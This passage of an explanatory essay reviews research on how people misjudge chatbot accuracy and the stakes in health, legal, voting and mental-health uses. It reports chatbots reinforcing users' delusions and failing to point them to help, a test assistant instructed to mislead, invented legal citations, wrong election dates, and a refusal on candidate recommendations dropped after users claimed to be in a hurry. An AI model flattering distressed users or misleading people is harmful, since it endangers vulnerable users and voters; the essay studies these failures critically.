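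The model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the model's explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance (0.5). On multiple-choice questions, they were overconfident. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

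The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time. Current chatbots do much better, so people's average overconfidence has probably fallen. There is less evidence that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant, which needs dry soil, every day. On average, participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55.

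### Distrust of good answers

People can also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether the people in photographs were over 21, saw an AI recommendation and then judged again. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its advice and 66.2% afterwards. If they had always followed the AI, their accuracy would have risen by 14.5 percentage points instead of 4.4.

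The form of the advice may explain why the photograph experiment's results differ from those of the chatbot studies. The AI in that experiment gave only its verdict, "over 21" or "under 21". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared bare verdicts with conversations and found that conversations changed people's minds much more often. People may therefore rely too little on good verdicts that come without reasons and too much on bad verdicts that come with them.

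### Learning from experience

The same study tested whether people learn which assistant to trust. Participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI that had hidden instructions to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After four conversations, the AI argued against the participant's answer to a fifth question.

When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. The feedback also worked less well when people were unsure. In an experiment with 123 students, the last question was one the student had little confidence about. The consistently wrong assistant still convinced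 61% of its users, even though they had just seen it proved wrong four times.

Students also couldn't tell from the feedback why the assistant was wrong. They rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations. The two call for different responses, since a chatbot that makes honest mistakes may be reliable on other subjects, while one instructed to mislead could be wrong wherever its operator wants.

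Everyday use seldom provides such prompt feedback, and people may apply what they learn to the wrong task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. For each 10 points higher that people estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was 95% accurate would therefore start the travel task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who believed it was 65% accurate.

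People then corrected their estimates by about half as much as the evidence justified. A run of errors that should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 60% would have lowered it only to about 70%. Someone who has seen a chatbot edit letters very well could therefore trust it too much when asking about this morning's news.

### Why wrong answers look right

People who don't know something are often vague or hesitant, so readers have some reason to treat fluent writing as a sign of competence. A language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the model's explanations. The shortest responses were about 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, while the longest ran to 115 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their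 AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

People were also much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". They may trust a machine more than a person. Another experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared AI and human advisers that were either always right or right half the time. People trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65% of the time.

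Search engines now show AI answers to people who haven't chosen to consult a chatbot. People who trusted these answers told the Reuters Institute that they were quick and convenient and drew on vast amounts of information, none of which shows that a particular answer is right. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, reports a survey suggesting that an answer can also gain credibility from its sources. If the sourcing is as unreliable as the EBU found, a citation to a respected source is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems.

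Readers could check an answer against its source, but that takes time. Only 14 of the 1,000 people in Warren and colleagues' survey said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Skipping the check is often sensible. A check is worth making when

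chance of an error × cost of acting on it > cost of checking

Suppose checking an answer takes three minutes and always catches a mistake. If 20% of answers are wrong, checking saves time on average whenever a mistake would waste more than 15 minutes, but if 2% are wrong, the mistake would have to waste more than two and a half hours. As chatbots improve, people will have good reason to check less, and they will probably miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

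### Labels that state uncertainty

A good remedy for misplaced trust lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Lowering trust in every answer equally is a poor remedy when the source is usually right. If nine in ten answers are right, someone who responds to a warning by rejecting answers at random will, on average, reject nine right answers for every wrong one.

Stating uncertainty can help people tell which answers to believe, if the statement is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of their explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. They kept only the ratings of versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both calibration and discernment improved for all three models. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, and no one used a chatbot that worked this way. People's own answers to the questions also did not become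 more accurate. Someone who knows that an answer is shaky may still not know the right one, but can tell when it is worth checking.

Inaccurate labels do the opposite. Warren and colleagues labeled answers as high or low confidence regardless of whether the answers were right. A high-confidence label raised an answer's perceived accuracy by 0.15 points on the five-point scale, about as much as being right did. Because the labels were unrelated to accuracy, the experiment could not show that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The result suggests that even accurate labels would have a modest effect in this form.

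People also interpret such labels differently. Of eight people the team interviewed, some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer. Marking the doubtful passages may be clearer, but Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made people rely less on wrong answers and also reject more right ones.

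Labeling a chatbot's answers as AI-made cannot help people tell which ones to believe, because every answer gets the same label. The label may not even lower trust, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was no less persuasive when it identified itself as an AI.

### Warnings and short lessons

General warnings can reduce trust in AI without helping people tell which answers to believe. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered trust in them by 0.45 standard deviations, but on average it did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. Even that gain does not prove that people chose better, because it measured only how sure they felt.

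*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a four-sentence warning that chatbots can make honest mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked about politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

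That figure averages the percentage reductions across topics. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points. People who saw no warning changed by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half, although the two averages weight the topics differently. Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, in effect a warning of its political bias, but this made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

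Overall trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was indistinguishable from zero, so the warning seems to have made people wary of persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But every chatbot in the experiments was used to persuade people on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. A warned person might resist an accurate correction just as strongly, a possibility Orchinik and Rand leave to future research.

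*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested discernment, but with standalone claims instead of a chatbot's answers. People rated 7 true and 13 false claims on a seven-point scale, and some first received a briefing on the tactics behind misinformation. The briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On unfamiliar claims it widened the gap by 0.42 points, and people became no more sceptical of true claims. This is the right kind of improvement, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that warnings reduce persuasion.

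People can also ask an AI to check claims for them, but doing so may weaken their own ability to spot false ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Talking with an AI helped them judge news items at the time, but their ability to detect fake news without help declined by 15%, according to a summary on MIT News. The sample was small, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The same summary suggests that people may learn more from an AI that asks questions than from one that gives them the verdict.

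## Misplaced trust in health, law, voting and mental distress

Trusting a chatbot's wrong advice about chest pain or an eviction notice can do far more harm than trusting its wrong advice about watering a houseplant. Misplaced trust does most harm where users cannot easily check an answer, where they discover mistakes too late to learn from them, and where a mistake is hard or impossible to undo. Some questions also depend on values and have no single right answer, so users cannot learn from later events that the advice was poor.

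Voting has all of these features. Registration rules differ from state to state, a voter who turns up a day late cannot vote in that election, and someone who chose a candidate after hearing only some of the arguments may never learn that there were others.

### What a wrong answer costs

The average cost of trusting a source depends on how often it is wrong, how often people believe it when it is wrong, and what happens when they act on the mistake:

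expected loss = chance of an error × chance the user accepts it × cost of acting on it

Suppose tenants ask a chatbot how long they have to challenge an eviction notice. The chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, 80% of tenants who get a wrong answer believe it, and missing the deadline costs £2,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000, or £80 per tenant. If the same chatbot were wrong about restaurants 20% of the time, people believed its wrong answers at the same rate, and a bad meal cost £10, the expected loss would be £1.60 per person, a fiftieth as much even though the chatbot would be wrong four times as often.

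The £80 loss is an average. Four in a hundred tenants lose £2,000 and the rest lose nothing, so most tenants' experience gives them no reason to be careful.

Whether £80 is too much depends on what the tenants would have done otherwise. Relying on a free adviser who was never wrong would still carry an expected loss of £200 if one tenant in ten could not get an appointment before the deadline. The best option in this example is to ask the chatbot and then check the deadline on an official website. If that check caught 90% of errors, the expected loss would fall to £10.

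### Health

A model's accuracy on medical questions is a poor predictor of what people will do with its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

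When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts suggest that communication failed on both sides. People left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and the models often listed several possible conditions without making clear which one mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

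Some people were shown a correct suggestion and did not use it, so too much trust is only part of the problem. Newer chatbots may ask better follow-up questions, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully than people role-playing an illness. But the study is still strong evidence against judging a health chatbot by its exam results.

People are also poor at spotting bad medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people questions from an online health forum, with answers from either the forum's doctors or GPT-3, a model from 2020. Four physicians had sorted the AI answers into more and less accurate ones. In the experiment that hid the source, people rated the accurate AI answers 4.26 out of 5 for trustworthiness, the inaccurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. The difference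 between the inaccurate AI answers and the doctors' answers could be due to chance.

The doctors' low score may reflect the forum more than medicine, because people found the doctors' answers harder to understand and some were carelessly written. The four people who sorted the AI answers may also have been too harsh. Three of them belonged to a group of physicians who knew which answers came from AI and rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians who did not know found no significant difference.

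GPT-3 is long out of date, and companies now sell chatbots specifically for health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of its safety, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the chatbot's 960 recommendations with the judgements of three physicians.

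ChatGPT did well on cases of moderate urgency but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and of lungs beginning to fail. The odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the description played down the symptoms. For example, if 10% of recommendations would otherwise have been less urgent, the share would rise to about 57%.

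*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases. A safer chatbot might reasonably recommend some unnecessary appointments to avoid missing emergencies, since an unnecessary appointment wastes time and money while a missed emergency can kill, but this one often made both mistakes.

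Only some of the 60 cases were emergencies, and the 16 versions of each were closely related, so the 52% figure is based on far fewer than 960 distinct emergencies. The researchers also tested the chatbot without real users, but Bean and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that users would do better than the model alone.

Chatbots are more clearly useful when a doctor will still make the decision. AAFP lists summarizing test results and preparing questions for an appointment as useful applications. The doctor has a good chance of catching a mistake in either at the appointment. For someone deciding at night whether to go to hospital, the alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine, a telephone advice line or waiting until morning. People in Bean and colleagues' control group, who used their own methods, also made many mistakes.

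### Law

Legal advice is even harder for a layperson to check, because two confident answers can cite different laws and reach opposite conclusions. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) had three lawyers and GPT-4o answer the same 18 questions on British traffic, planning and property law. UK residents then rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9.

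| What participants knew | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred the AI's advice to the lawyers' when they did not know who had written it, and had no clear preference when they did. Naming the source seems to have raised confidence in the lawyers without lowering confidence in the AI. But this comparison is between different groups of people, and the evidence that the source made a difference was weak. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the AI's answers from the lawyers' only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.59).

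The AI's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, so length does not explain the preference. The AI's answers also used more complex language. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complex language as a sign of quality, but they did not test this.

They did not check whether the advice was right either, so the preference was not necessarily a mistake. Still, two of the examples they print are worrying. One question described a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section prohibited, whereas the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. In the other, a council had rejected someone's metal fence, and GPT-4o advised the owner to comply. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission unless the property has special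 protection, for instance in a conservation area. Someone who read only GPT-4o's answer might have given up a fence they were entitled to build, probably without ever learning that the advice was wrong.

Lawyers can make such mistakes too. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer suing an airline for a client relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge found out before the client could benefit from them. Most laypeople who rely on a chatbot have no one like a judge to catch an error before it does damage.

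The chatbot answered at once, though, while the unpaid lawyers in the experiment often took days or weeks. In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of people said they would probably use a language model for legal advice, with the share ranging from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. Many of them could not afford a lawyer for a small dispute. But the experiment leaves out much of what makes a lawyer worth paying. A real lawyer asks questions before advising, and a client can sue over negligent advice to recover some of the loss.

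### Voting

Whether a chatbot gives the right registration deadline is easier to judge than whether its legal advice is sound. Even so, tests before the 2026 midterms produced very different error rates:

| Test | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Common voter questions in three states | No factual errors, down from 7–8% in autumn 2025 |
| Forum AI, published in May | Questions about elections in the news | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
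| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June | Voting rules in ten states | 12% of English answers outdated or wrong, another 16% incomplete or unclear |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Practical questions about voting | 13.9% of answers outdated or wrong |
| *The Washington Post*, October | Voter guides for an address in every county | 22% of guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one |

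The differences come partly from the questions. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where outdated answers are most likely. The Forum AI test, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), covered elections among a wide range of news topics.

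Results also depend on what counts as an error. The perfect score in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) is much less impressive than it sounds. During the test, Google began answering election questions with bare lists of links, which cannot contain a false statement, and at least 79 of the 402 answers were of this kind. An answer could also pass while leaving out some candidates, as 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about races for governor did. *The Washington Post*'s test has the same complication because 48% of the guides named no district. When those are included in the total, about 11% of guides named a wrong one.

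Some of the mistakes could have kept people from voting. De la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta's chatbot twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. All six models also did worse in Spanish, with 55% of answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. They did much better at rejecting false claims about fraud or rigged machines, and none endorsed such claims in more than 4% of its answers in English. A chatbot can reject a well-known conspiracy theory and still get a local deadline wrong, because debunkings of the theory are widespread, while the deadline may appear on only a few official pages.

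*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), which describes a test by *The Washington Post*, traces one wrong district in ChatGPT's answers to a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the error. Before then, a voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against the site would have found the same wrong district.

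The companies disputed some results and changed some products. Schaul and Duncan report that Amazon paused voter guides on its Alexa assistant. Alexa and Claude had each named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, but these had not prevented the errors.

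In the October test of practical questions, Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer channel, where some safeguards may be missing. The researchers replied that they had compared the two channels and found similar answers. The same objection applies to five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, so that study's figures are a rough guide to what voters saw.

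Sending people to an official source is an easy way to reduce the chance that they accept a chatbot's error. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, which it can't determine without the voter's address, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions.

Official websites are also the best alternative to chatbots for deadlines and polling places, but they are much less help in comparing candidates. One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he used to read the local paper to work out which candidates shared his values. Using a chatbot felt easier, but he was "not sure that everything was correct".

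A chatbot built to inform voters may help them more than their usual sources do. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Compared with people who used their preferred sources, those who used an AI guide based on nonpartisan data reported less hostility towards the other party and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. They also rated the guide as accurate, but people judge accuracy poorly, so this is weak evidence that it was. In the UK AI Security Institute's trials, general-purpose chatbots informed people about as well as web searches did, but those trials covered political issues, not deadlines or local candidates.

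### Recommendations and one-sided answers

Choosing a candidate also depends on what a voter cares about, so a recommendation can be poor even if it contains no mistakes. For *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), NPR posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that after two or three prompts, often including the excuse that the user was in a hurry, all except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative. None listed candidates for the independent.

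OpenAI replied that the test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that Claude's two lists followed the criteria in the prompts, and said it had since updated Claude's instructions on voting advice. Both replies have some merit, since the test included only a few conversations and many ordinary voter guides also match candidates to a voter's priorities. But a refusal is a weak safeguard if users can get past it by claiming to be in a hurry.

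A list built on one issue can also mislead by what it omits. For example, a voter might ask about rent control and get three sound arguments for it and none against. The voter could catch a wrong election date by comparing it with the official one, but here every sentence may be true, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the omission. The voter would notice it only if they already knew the missing arguments.

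Voting doesn't reveal the omission either. A voter given the wrong date finds out when the polling station is closed, but one given only half the arguments can vote without noticing that anything was missing. The slant is even harder to notice when the voter agrees with it, as in the experiments where people considered a chatbot that shared their opinions unbiased.

A user can check an answer for slant by asking for the strongest case on the other side, or by asking the opposite question in a new conversation and comparing the two answers. This takes a minute, but people have to suspect a problem before they try it. It also does not show them how much weight each side deserves. An answer that gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would be more misleading than one that said firmly that they do not.

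### Mental distress

When someone in distress describes their life to a chatbot, it usually has only their side of the story. A friend might know that the neighbours are not spying on them, or notice that the person has not slept for days. A chatbot that accepts what it reads and responds warmly could strengthen a false belief, which is hard for a person losing touch with reality to check.

Doctors have described cases that fit this concern. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot at first expressed some doubt but then encouraged her, with the reassurance that gave the report its title. However, she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in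 hospital but later relapsed, again after losing sleep.

Lawsuits describe worse outcomes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Such cases can show what a chatbot wrote, but not how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot.

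OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures give an idea of how many users are at risk, but not of how many ChatGPT has harmed. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service of this size would have many such users even if it did no harm.

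OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company wrote both the test and the standards. It also chose hard cases, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use.

Independent tests have used scripted users because deliberately exposing vulnerable people to harmful replies would be unethical. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which a user's delusion grew over 12 messages and often led towards a dangerous plan, then ran each one with eight models. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never suggested getting help or otherwise tried to protect the user. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the danger. In the test published in February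 2026, ChatGPT Health was still inconsistent in directing people to crisis support in cases involving suicidal thoughts, according to epocrates.

These tests show that some widely used models have reinforced delusions and missed warning signs. It is still unknown whether this makes people ill or worsens an existing illness. The experiments on sycophancy make it plausible, because people became more certain of their views when a model agreed with them, but the participants were discussing politics or everyday quarrels.

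Chatbots can also help people in distress, at least under supervision. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among Therabot users with depression, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison for judging a therapy, but a realistic one for the many people who cannot get an appointment. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in when a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger. Usually nobody monitors people's conversations with general-purpose chatbots in this way.
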